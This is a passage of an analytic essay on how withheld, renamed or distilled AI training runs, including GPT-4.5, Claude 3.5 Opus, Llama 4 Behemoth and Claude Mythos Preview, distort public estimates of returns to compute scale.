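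Nvidia described its teacher model openly, so a careful reader can correct for it, but many developers don't disclose distillation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. This estimate leaves out known distilled models, and including them changes it only to about fivefold. This suggests that the known distilled models made little difference to the overall trend, but undisclosed ones could have had a larger effect. Ho and colleagues consider it possible that even OpenAI's o3, a leading model when it came out, was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

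The teacher model may also belong to another company. Epoch AI describes how developers with less compute can train on data generated by models from developers with more. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends that developers count the compute used for teachers and for discarded branches of training, but would let them leave out openly available resources. Even under disclosure rules like these, a student model whose teacher was an open model could look more efficient than it was.

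### Strong models that stay private

Withholding the strongest models can make returns to scale look worse. Suppose developers in the same example release models scoring up to 65 and keep better ones for internal use or selected customers. This removes about 0.1% of the smaller runs and 16% of the larger ones, so the average gain looks like 8.6 points instead of 10. If developers also discard every model that scores below 50, the gain looks like 4.9 points, because the missing weak models raise the average for the smaller size and the missing strong models lower it for the larger size.

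Missing runs distort the best public score more directly. No released model in this example scores above 65, although nearly one in six large runs does. Outsiders may mistake this ceiling, which results from companies' release decisions, for a limit of the technology.

The effect of missing models on apparent returns to scale depends on why they were withheld. Developers worried about safety or copying are likely to withhold their most capable models. Developers may also withhold large models because they are expensive to serve, whether or not the models turned out well for their size. That would leave the estimate of the average gain from scale unbiased but based on fewer models.

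### The direction of each bias

A run released under a lesser name has a public score, so any bias comes from the compute that people assign to it. Suppose a run of 10²⁶ FLOP scores 60 and outsiders assume it used half that compute. Compared with a model that scored 50 with 10²⁵ FLOP, it seems to have gained 10 points from a fivefold increase, or 14.3 points per tenfold increase, when the true rate is 10. If outsiders instead assume that a small model with a flagship's name used a flagship's compute, returns look worse than they are. A delayed model has little effect on the average gain once it is released, but until then the best public result may be out of date.

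The table shows the likely direction of bias in estimates based only on released models. "Too high" means large runs look better than they are.

| What happened to the run | Average gain from a larger run | Best result at a large scale | Chance that a large run succeeds | What would change the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned or shelved because it was weak | Too high | Little effect | Too high | A bar that rises more slowly than expected scores removes more of the small runs, and makes the average gain too low |
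| Shelved although it was strong | Too low | Too low | Too low | Withholding strong small models more often would make the average gain too high |
| One of several hidden attempts, with only the best released | Too high | Little effect, or too high if the best score was luck in testing | Too high | More attempts at small sizes than at large ones would make the average gain too low |
| Replaced at release by a smaller model trained from it | Too low | Too low if the larger model was better | Unknown, because the teacher's own result is missing | Distilling mainly the larger of the released models would make the average gain too high |
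| Released under a lesser name | Too high if outsiders assume too little compute | Too low, because the score appears at a smaller scale | Too high if nobody counts it as a failed flagship | Assuming too much compute would make the average gain too low |
| Not yet released | Little effect | Too low for now | Unknown for now | If the delay is due to poor results, the average gain and the chance of success are too high for now |
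| Never started because small tests discouraged it | Too high | Little effect | Too high for an untested plan | If developers with better methods choose smaller runs, the average gain is too low; if small tests reject recipes that would have worked at scale, the best result is too low |

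## A large run released under a lesser name: GPT-4.5

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released on 27 February 2025, is the clearest known case of a large run released under a more modest name than people expected. Most information about the period before its release comes from anonymous sources. OpenAI later said a good deal about the model and the run, but in 2025 it did not publish the training compute, the figure that matters most for judging the effect of scale.

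### Orion before the release

OpenAI's codename for the project was Orion. In November 2024, Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati reported in The Information that the GPT models appeared to be improving more slowly and that OpenAI was changing its strategy in response. According to their article, as quoted in the Obsolete Newsletter, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff in May 2024 that Orion would probably be significantly better than the previous flagship, released a year earlier. Employees who had used or tested Orion said it beat earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3. One thought it was better at language tasks but perhaps no better at coding.

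The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is a demanding standard for Orion because it came with a much larger increase in compute. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* puts GPT-3 at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 to 2.5 × 10²⁵, roughly 70 to 80 times as much. Outside estimates put Orion at about ten times GPT-4. If quality rises by a fixed amount with each tenfold increase in compute, Orion's gain should have been a little over half as large as GPT-4's. A gain described as "far smaller" could match that prediction or fall short of it.

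Anonymous staff also said that Orion had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through its training, according to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*. If the whole run used ten times GPT-4's compute, Orion needed about 2.5 times GPT-4's compute to match it. This comparison may make the newer design look less efficient than it was, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, so an unfinished model tends to do worse than a finished one trained with the same compute.

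On 20 December the Wall Street Journal published a gloomier account. According to PYMNTS's summary, *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*, the project, "known as GPT-5 and code-named Orion", had been under way for more than 18 months, was over budget and months late, and might need more data than exists. A six-month run could cost about half a billion dollars in computing alone. TechSpot adds that OpenAI had done at least two large training runs. The first went more slowly than expected, which suggested a full-scale run would take an extremely long time. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had expected the model in mid-2024.

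These accounts are hard to reconcile. The Information's sources described a model that had finished training, while the Journal's sources, six weeks later, described a project that might still fail. OpenAI may still have been trying to improve on the finished model, or the two groups of sources may have used the name Orion for different things. Nobody has publicly matched the Journal's two runs to GPT-4.5. If one of them produced GPT-4.5, the other may have been a preliminary test or a separate missing run.

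### The release

On 12 February 2025, Altman confirmed in a post on X that OpenAI would release the model it had called Orion as GPT-4.5 (Fortune, 2025). He wrote that it would be the company's last model without chain-of-thought reasoning, and that GPT-5 would come later and combine the GPT line with the reasoning models.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described the model as the company's largest and listed its scores alongside those of GPT-4o and o3-mini, a small reasoning model.

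| Test | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, by a wide margin on factual recall, but was far behind o3-mini in mathematics and coding. Human testers preferred GPT-4.5's answers to GPT-4o's on 57% to 63% of queries, depending on the kind of query.

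GPT-4 does not appear in these results, although it is the natural baseline for the effect of scale. GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4 but was trained with better methods, and tmychow argues that the many improved models released between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 hid what the extra pretraining had achieved. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* suggests that the latest version of GPT-4o had learned from Orion through distillation. If so, some of GPT-4o's performance came from the large run, and the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 understates what that run achieved.

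Running the model was expensive. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* gives the price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) puts that at 15 to 30 times GPT-4o's price. It was only 2.5 times GPT-4's price at launch, however. OpenAI at first offered the model in ChatGPT only to subscribers paying $200 a month, because it lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. It also warned that it might not keep offering GPT-4.5 to developers through its API. About six weeks later, according to tmychow, it announced that it would withdraw the model.

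The model's system card, a safety document that OpenAI (2025) published at launch, contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model, but it is OpenAI's largest LLM". Kahn reports that OpenAI deleted the first part within hours, for unclear reasons. The original text also stated that GPT-4.5 brought no new frontier capabilities compared with the reasoning models and scored below them on most tests of dangerous capabilities. "Frontier" therefore seems to have referred to the model's capabilities. Anyone who took it to mean scale would have left OpenAI's largest released run off a list of its most important runs.

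### Whether OpenAI meant Orion to be GPT-5

Two former OpenAI employees told Kahn that the company had intended Orion to be GPT-5. They said that it never showed the broad improvement people would have expected from that name, and that OpenAI chose a name that suggested a smaller advance. The Journal's sources also called the project GPT-5. Epoch AI thinks it likely that Orion was meant to be GPT-5, and Lee (2025) took the same view in his headline, *OpenAI just released GPT-5*.

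OpenAI gave a different explanation. Kantrowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen*, asked Chen on release day why the model wasn't GPT-5. Chen answered that OpenAI names its models according to the improvement it expects from a given increase in compute and efficiency, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-3.5, and that "this model aligns with what 4.5 would be". Epoch AI notes that OpenAI has historically increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole version number. A tenfold increase is half of that on a logarithmic scale, which is consistent with Chen's explanation.

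OpenAI appears never to have publicly called Orion GPT-5. In November 2024 The Information reported that the model might not get a GPT name, so the company may have settled the name late. But the lack of an official statement is weak evidence about internal plans, which former employees are better placed than outsiders to know. Chen's explanation came after the results were known, when OpenAI had an obvious interest in presenting the name as routine.

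Both accounts could be true. Managers may have wanted the next flagship to be GPT-5 while the researchers were planning a tenfold step, hoping that better methods would make up the difference. Alternatively, OpenAI may have planned a much larger run and settled for tenfold. The name "4.5" would then describe the compute correctly but leave out a failed attempt at something bigger. That attempt would count in any estimate of how often large runs succeed, though it would not change GPT-4.5's score or compute.

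### The engineers' account of the run

In April 2025 OpenAI published a conversation with members of the team about the training. According to Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of notes on the recording, work began about two years before the conversation, when the team knew that a large new computing cluster was coming. They planned for about a year before starting the run and aimed for a model ten times smarter than GPT-4. This is the best evidence that the tenfold step was planned from the start, although "ten times smarter" is not a measurement and the team was recalling the plan after the release.

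ZenML's *Training and Deploying GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that the team first did several large test runs. These were among the derisking experiments described earlier, and some may have been large enough to count as missing runs, but OpenAI gave no compute figures for them. The final run used tens of thousands of chips in more than one cluster. Using multiple clusters forced the engineers to change how they tracked the training state. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* concludes that they could not have trained the model with the systems they had used for GPT-4.

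The team started the run with known problems unresolved and worked on them during training. Hardware failures were frequent at first but became much rarer as the engineers learned how the new equipment behaved. One fault was in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, whose function for adding up numbers occasionally failed on a code path few other users reached. The run also showed several apparently separate problems, and the engineers voted on the likely cause. The actual cause received the fewest votes, and fixing it resolved all of these problems. Some other changes during the run improved the model more than the team had expected.

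When Kantrowitz asked about reports that OpenAI had stopped and started the run, Chen replied that the company often pauses runs to diagnose them and make changes, and had done so with GPT-4 and the reasoning models. Such restarts are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4.5 had unusual problems.

OpenAI's staff said the larger run brought the improvement they had projected from smaller ones. Chen told Kantrowitz that the company projects performance from all its earlier models and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection, with "the same returns" as before. According to ZenML's account of the engineers' conversation, the scaling laws also held at the new size, although different aspects of the model scaled in different ways. The team judged progress mainly by loss on text excluded from training, including OpenAI's private code, because public tests may leak into the training data.

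This testimony is informative because it comes from people who had seen the measurements, but at the time OpenAI published neither the predicted loss nor the measured one. It did not release a loss record that includes GPT-4.5 until November 2026. The repairs also complicate the claim. If a team investigates whenever the loss rises above its projection and keeps making changes until the loss comes down, a final loss close to the projection is less surprising than it would be without those changes. The result shows that a skilled team could get the expected return at this scale, but not how often an attempt would do so.

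The engineers also said that they were no longer "compute constrained on the best models we can produce". For some parts of the training, good data had become scarcer than compute. The Information's and the Journal's sources had also mentioned a data shortage. The two accounts are compatible, because a model can perform as predicted while its developer expects data for the next tenfold step to be harder to find.

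### GPT-5 and the meaning of version numbers

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had very likely used less compute to train it than GPT-4.5. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each taken far more training compute than the model before it.

Epoch AI thinks the main reason was that post-training had become a much better investment. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. The new reasoning methods then made tripling the small post-training budget at least as useful as tripling the large pretraining budget. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The new methods would match its performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training, saving about 90%. Epoch AI says the size of this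 saving is a rough estimate and depends on the benchmark.

OpenAI could have applied those methods to GPT-4.5, but it was short of time and of compute for the experiments. Epoch AI adds that OpenAI lacked enough suitable post-training data, and that Anthropic's models had been consistently ahead in coding. Using a smaller base model let OpenAI release a better product sooner.

The comparison covers only the final training runs. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. So OpenAI was still interested in using more compute, and was using more of it for experiments.

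Version numbers are now a misleading guide to how scale affects quality. Suppose, with invented figures, that GPT-4 scores 50 on some test, GPT-4.5 scores 60 with ten times GPT-4's compute, and GPT-5 scores 70 with five times GPT-4's compute. Someone who assumes that each version used ten times the compute of the last will think GPT-5 used 100 times GPT-4's compute, and will attribute 10 points to each tenfold increase. But GPT-5 gained 20 points from GPT-4 with only five times the compute, while GPT-4.5 gained 10 points with ten times the compute, so something besides scale must be responsible for the difference.

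If OpenAI had called GPT-4.5 "GPT-5", people counting generations would have assumed a hundredfold increase in compute and seen a gain of only 10 points, or 5 per tenfold increase. With the name GPT-4.5, they would assume the correct tenfold increase or ignore the model as a minor update. Renaming a model leaves its result in the public record but changes what people compare it with, so it misleads those who count generations but not those who plot scores against compute.

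The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models were trained with less than three times its compute, while the training compute of the largest models grew about fivefold a year. The best models were mostly no longer the biggest, so comparing a company's flagships from year to year no longer showed how fast its training runs were growing.

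### Plotting a model whose compute is secret

One objection to the claim that renaming does not affect a chart of scores against compute is that nobody outside OpenAI knows where GPT-4.5 belongs on the chart. Axios' *OpenAI debuts GPT-4.5, its biggest model yet* (2025) reported that OpenAI declined to give the model's size or training compute at launch. Interconnects says that the usual estimate of ten times GPT-4's training compute does not come from any released number, and reaches it by guessing that OpenAI used five times as many parameters and twice as much data as for GPT-4.

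Statements from OpenAI point to a similar figure but are ambiguous. Chen's "next order of magnitude" combines efficiency gains with extra compute, so if better methods supplied a factor of three, actual operations rose only about 3.3-fold. The system card described GPT-4.5 as "improving on GPT-4's computational efficiency by more than 10x", which, read literally, refers to efficiency alone. A tenfold efficiency gain on top of ten times the compute would amount to a hundredfold increase, and by Chen's rule the model should then have been called GPT-5. The sentence was more likely a loose description of the same single factor of ten.

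These differences greatly affect the estimated return. A 10-point improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 would imply a gain of about 19 points per tenfold increase in compute if compute rose 3.3-fold, but only 7.7 points if it rose twentyfold.

The model's name can also influence the compute estimate. Someone who knows the hundredfold convention may treat "4.5" as evidence of a tenfold increase, and a chart that uses the resulting estimate then relies on the version number without showing it. One of tmychow's three estimates of GPT-4's compute multiplies GPT-3's by 100 because the version number rose by one. The other two use reported details of the model and of the chips that trained it, and they agree reasonably well, so the version-based estimate matters little. There is much less independent evidence for GPT-4.5. Its high price suggests a large model, but prices also reflect demand and the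 shortage of chips.

tmychow's test of whether GPT-4.5 fell short depends on this uncertain figure. He fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of 2024, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the assumption that Meta's methods changed little in that time. He then extended the trend to ten times GPT-4's compute and found that GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded it. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in returns. But if OpenAI used twenty times GPT-4's compute, the trend would predict a higher score and GPT-4.5 would look less impressive. Differences between Meta's post-training and OpenAI's could also shift the result in either direction.

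The objection therefore holds against precise estimates of the return from GPT-4.5, but it has much less force against conclusions that depend only on the order of the models. If GPT-4.5 used more compute than GPT-5, as Epoch AI thinks very likely, then the smaller run has the higher version number, whatever the exact figures are.

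## Announced models that were withheld from the public: Claude 3.5 Opus, Llama 4 Behemoth and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic and Meta have announced three large models that, unlike GPT-4.5, most people never got to use. Anthropic promised Claude 3.5 Opus in June 2024 and never released it. Meta previewed Llama 4 Behemoth in April 2025, made claims about its test scores, and later abandoned it. In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in detail but restricted it to selected organisations. Anonymous sources called the results of Claude 3.5 Opus and Behemoth disappointing, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding ways to break into computer systems.

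### Claude 3.5 Opus

In 2024 Claude models came in three sizes: Haiku (small), Sonnet (medium) and Opus (large). Anthropic announced a new medium model that June, in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and promised to release Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year". Willison (2024), in *Wayback Machine*, used an archived copy to show that the list of models on Anthropic's website still included Claude 3.5 Opus on 8 October but no longer did on 22 October. By then Anthropic had an improved version of the June model, which it also named Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

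Bloomberg reported in November that Anthropic was having trouble with Claude 3.5 Opus, citing two people familiar with the matter. One of them said that Anthropic had trained the model and found that it performed better on tests than the older Opus, but "not by as much as it should", given its size and what it cost to build and run. NDTV reproduces the article under the title *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Are Struggling to Build More Advanced AI*.

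A spokesperson told Bloomberg that removing Opus from the website was a "marketing decision to only show available and benchmarked models". Willison's comparison shows that the page still listed Claude 3.5 Haiku on 22 October, although it wasn't available yet either. Anthropic had published test results for Haiku by November, so the explanation works if results alone were enough for a model to be listed. That would imply that Anthropic had no Opus results it was ready to publish.

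The spokesperson also referred Bloomberg to an interview with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei would not give a date but said that "the plan is still to have a Claude 3.5 Opus", according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*.

In December, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) gave a rival account in *Scaling Laws*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They wrote that Anthropic had finished training Claude 3.5 Opus and that it "performed well, with it scaling appropriately", but that Anthropic kept it in-house to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Opus reportedly wrote synthetic training data and helped with reward modelling, in which a model scores another model's answers during reinforcement learning. The improved Sonnet cost about as much to run as the old one but performed much better, so Anthropic had little reason to sell a more expensive model.

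Amodei seemed to reject this in January 2025, when he denied rumours in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that Anthropic had used a bigger or costlier model to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* took this as a denial that data from Claude 3.5 Opus had gone into Sonnet. But Amodei also wrote that Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months earlier, roughly between January and April 2024. That fits the June version, but SemiAnalysis was writing about the October one. Both versions were called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so his denial may cover both or only the June one.

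Neither account has much evidence behind it. Bloomberg's central claim comes from one anonymous person, though it fits the slipping timetable and a remark in Amodei's essay, which named no model, that AI companies use some of their chips to train larger models that are not ready or "needed more than one try to get right". SemiAnalysis gave no source and no test result for Claude 3.5 Opus. Its account would explain why the October Sonnet was so strong, scoring 49% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, the best result at the time. But Amodei credited that progress to improvements in pretraining and post-training. In November he was also still talking about releasing Opus, which weakens the claim that Anthropic had already found a better use for the model, unless the plan changed afterwards.

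The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. Both say that Anthropic finished training the model and that it was expensive to run. "Scaling appropriately" could mean that the pretraining loss fell as predicted, while Bloomberg's source was comparing test scores with costs. Both accounts can be true, because a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The safest reading is that Claude 3.5 Opus improved on its predecessor by too little to justify its cost. It is not known whether it also fell short of what Anthropic's scaling law predicted.

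Anthropic's next Opus release was Claude Opus 4, on 22 May 2025, according to Vice's *Anthropic Finally Launches Claude Opus 4.5 AI*. Outsiders don't know whether Claude Opus 4 built on any of the training for Claude 3.5 Opus.

### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta disclosed much more about Behemoth. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), published on 5 April, announced the release of two smaller models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed Behemoth as the company's most powerful model yet. All three are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their many sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Behemoth had nearly 2 trillion parameters, of which 288 billion were active for any one token. Meta wrote that Behemoth was "still training" but already beat GPT-4.5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 Pro on several science and mathematics tests, including MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond.

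Meta didn't disclose Behemoth's training compute, but outsiders can estimate it roughly with the rule C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of active parameters for a mixture-of-experts model. Meta said the data mixture for the Llama 4 models contained more than 30 trillion tokens, but didn't say how much of it Behemoth used. If Behemoth trained on 30 trillion tokens, the run took about 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported using 32,000 GPUs at 390 trillion operations per second each. At that speed, the training would have taken about 48 days without interruptions, so the estimate is plausible.

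This would be a surprisingly small increase in compute over Meta's previous flagship. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article with a post-mortem of Behemoth, reports that the largest Llama 3 model trained on 15 trillion tokens. With 405 billion parameters, that model used about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Behemoth had nearly five times as many parameters in total but would have used only 1.4 times the compute. Patel and colleagues seem to think that Behemoth needed three to four times as much data as Llama 3, which would raise the ratio to between 2.1 and 2.8. If scores rise 10 points with each tenfold increase in compute, as in the earlier examples, these ratios would add between 1.5 and 4.5 points, before counting any gain from better methods. Scale alone might therefore not have made even a successful Behemoth look much better than its predecessor.

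Meta also used Behemoth as a teacher model. It trained Maverick by codistillation, in which the student learns while the teacher is still being trained. Behemoth produced a probability for every possible next token, and Maverick learned from those probabilities and from the actual next token. Behemoth's own training already required these probabilities, so for most of the data, using them to train Maverick took little extra computation. Meta credited the quality of both Scout and Maverick to distillation from Behemoth, but its technical description covers only Maverick. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* lists the distillation details among the things Meta did not disclose.

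#### Delay and abandonment

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta was delaying Behemoth. Engineers were struggling to improve the model significantly, and staff questioned whether it improved enough on earlier versions to justify a release, according to Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025). Meta's internal target for releasing it moved from April to June and then to "fall or later". Nusca (2025), in *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*, notes that Meta never publicly committed to a date. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta Plans to Abandon Llama 4 Behemoth. But Why?* reports that the Journal's sources said engineers and researchers worried the model would not live up to Meta's public statements about it.

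In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but had delayed it because it performed poorly in internal tests. The teams working on Behemoth stopped running new tests on it after Meta announced a new superintelligence lab in June. Slashdot's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab Considers Shift To Closed AI Model*, which summarises the article, describes the lab's talks about dropping Behemoth as preliminary. Meta's reply, quoted in a TechCrunch article that BusinessGhana republished as *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, did not address Behemoth's performance. A spokesperson said, "We haven’t released everything we’ve developed historically".

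The decision seems to have been final by August. Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again* (2025) cites a New York Times report that the team under Alexandr Wang, Meta's new chief AI officer, had abandoned Behemoth and was building a new model from scratch. Nothing in 2026 suggests that Meta revived it. *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, July 2026) describes the "disastrous Llama 4 release" as the event that led Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to rebuild its AI organisation. If the New York Times was right that training had finished, Behemoth is a shelved model rather than an abandoned run.

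#### The reported training faults

Patel and colleagues blamed several technical choices for the failure. One concerned attention, the mechanism that lets a model use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. With ordinary attention, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. To save memory, Meta divided the text into fixed blocks, and in most layers a token could draw only on earlier tokens in its own block. The first token of each block therefore had no context in those layers. This made it hard for the model to follow a chain of reasoning longer than one block, and Patel and colleagues believe that Meta lacked the tests to notice the problem in time.

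Partway through the run, Meta also changed how the model assigned tokens to experts. At first it used expert choice routing, which picks the most suitable tokens for each expert. This gives every expert the same amount of work, but several experts may process one token while another token gets little processing. It also works badly once a model is in use, because the model then generates one token at a time and each expert has very few to choose from. Meta therefore switched to token choice routing, which picks a fixed number of experts for each token. Such switches are normal for models that start with expert choice, but Patel and colleagues believe this model ended up meaningfully worse than if Meta had used token choice throughout.

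Meta also changed the data during the run, replacing public collections of web pages such as Common Crawl with pages from its own web crawler. The new data was generally better, but the team struggled to clean it and remove duplicates at that scale. Patel and colleagues also describe competing research directions and weak leadership. The team adopted some design choices without proper ablations, which are experiments that change one component at a time to measure its effect.

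Meta has not confirmed this diagnosis, and SemiAnalysis presents much of it as belief without naming its sources. The Wall Street Journal also reported that training problems had held back the model's performance, according to Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model, Behemoth, says WSJ*. If the diagnosis is broadly right, Behemoth was an execution failure, a run that disappoints because of training mistakes rather than because scale brings little. Meta still got some value from the run. Patel and colleagues think distillation let Scout and Maverick avoid some of the larger model's design flaws, although neither was the best model of its size.

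### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually capable. The model's *System Card* (2026), dated 7 April, reported a "striking leap" in test scores over Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, and announced that Anthropic would not make the new model generally available. The main reason was cybersecurity, because in Anthropic's tests the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. This ability could help attackers as well as defenders trying to repair software.

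Anthropic states that its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks, did not require this restriction. The company judged that the risk of catastrophe remained low, and that even a general release would leave the risk from new chemical and biological weapons low, though with substantial uncertainty. Outsiders therefore could not have predicted the restriction from Anthropic's published rules.

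Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. The terms of access limited its use to cybersecurity. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement.

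Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic's own chart showed the model ahead of its public rivals on several tests but behind Mythos Preview. Companies seldom publish comparisons with a better unreleased model, and this one let outsiders see roughly how far the best public Claude trailed Mythos Preview.

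Anthropic announced no commercial release for Mythos Preview, as *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* noted at the time. It first extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and later in 2026 it released another model in two versions. Anthropic describes Claude Fable 5 as the version for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without some of those safeguards, and at first only a few trusted partners could use it. US export controls then interrupted access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for some US organisations after the government approved.

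By November 2026 Anthropic had reached version 5.2 of both Mythos and Fable. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos 5.2, while Fable 5.2 gives everyone else the same underlying model with safeguards. Anthropic thus sold models of similar ability to the public once it could block the most dangerous uses, which supports the reason it gave in April for withholding Mythos Preview. High running costs may also have played a part. Mythos Preview cost about three times as much per token as Mythos 5.2 does now, although prices depend on more than running costs.

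Anthropic has not published enough to show whether the public ever received the model from the original Mythos Preview run. Its product page calls Mythos 5 "the latest update for Mythos Preview", but its system card calls it "a new large language model". If Mythos 5 came from further post-training of the same base, the run behind Mythos Preview reached the public as Fable 5. If Anthropic pretrained a new model, the original is still partly missing from the public record. *Behold Mythos!* lists the parameter count, architecture and training methods of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as undisclosed.

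### What each absence does to the public record

| | Claude 3.5 Opus | Llama 4 Behemoth | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer announced | A release "later this year" (June 2024) | A preview with size, training details and claims about scores (April 2025) | A system card and access for selected organisations (April 2026) |
| Test scores | None published | Meta's own, from before it finished training | Many from Anthropic, plus outside tests of specific risks |
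| Training compute | Not disclosed | Not disclosed; about 5 to 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the estimates above | Not disclosed |
| Developer's stated reason | None for the missing release; "marketing decision" for its removal from the website | None specific to Behemoth | Its ability to find and exploit security flaws |
| Reason reported by others | Too little improvement for its size and cost, or more useful for training Sonnet | Poor performance in internal tests | Same as the stated reason |
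| What the public got | Improved Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024), then Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Scout and Maverick (April 2025) | Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026), then Claude Fable 5 |

Claude 3.5 Opus has no public benchmark scores or compute figure, so charts of scores against compute can't include it. Leaving it out makes returns to scale look too good if it improved less than its size warranted, as Bloomberg's source said, and too poor if it scaled well, as SemiAnalysis reported. Because Anthropic withheld it, the company released no new model of its largest size for 14 months, from March 2024 to May 2025. Anyone following Claude's progress during that time was following Sonnet. If Opus helped train Sonnet, as SemiAnalysis also reported, a compute figure for Sonnet would leave out the compute used to train Opus.

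Behemoth's scores are public, but nobody outside Meta can check them. Meta chose which tests to report and did not say which version of the model it tested. By contrast, anyone can download Scout and Maverick and test them again, which is a useful check because Meta had privately tried 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before the same launch. *The Llama 4 herd* still says Behemoth is in training, more than a year after Meta reportedly abandoned it. A set of technical notes with almost the same title, *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), still lists Behemoth as a "previewed teacher model" in its overview.

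Details can also become more specific as people repeat them. Lockwood's *Llama 4* says that Behemoth trained on more than 30 trillion tokens, but Meta gave that figure for the Llama 4 data mixture as a whole. Someone who put this number into the 6ND rule and added Meta's claims about the scores would have what looked like an ordinary data point for a successful large run, while someone relying on the newspaper reports would count the run as a failure. Lockwood records both accounts, noting that Meta dropped the model for poor performance despite claiming that it beat GPT-4.5. Both can be true, since a model can win on several mathematics and science tests and still disappoint elsewhere. But the favourable results are tied to named benchmarks, so they are easier to copy into a dataset. Anyone compiling one should mark them as the developer's claims about an unreleased model and leave them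 out when fitting a scaling law.

Mythos Preview is much better documented. Anthropic published results on many standard tests, and outside groups, including government organisations, examined the model for particular risks. These results show what was possible in April 2026, but Anthropic didn't disclose the compute, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from scale. A list of generally available models would have understated Anthropic's best result that month, because Claude Opus 4.7 would have been the company's top model on it.

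Releasing the model with safeguards fills only part of this gap. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, the public version, Fable 5.2, scores 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%. Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where the safeguards intervene, so Fable 5.2 is a good guide to the underlying model on that test. On the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, Anthropic reports 76.3% for Mythos 5.2 and no score for Fable 5.2, so people without special access can't check the model's capabilities in the area that led Anthropic to restrict it.

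## Runs known only from indirect evidence

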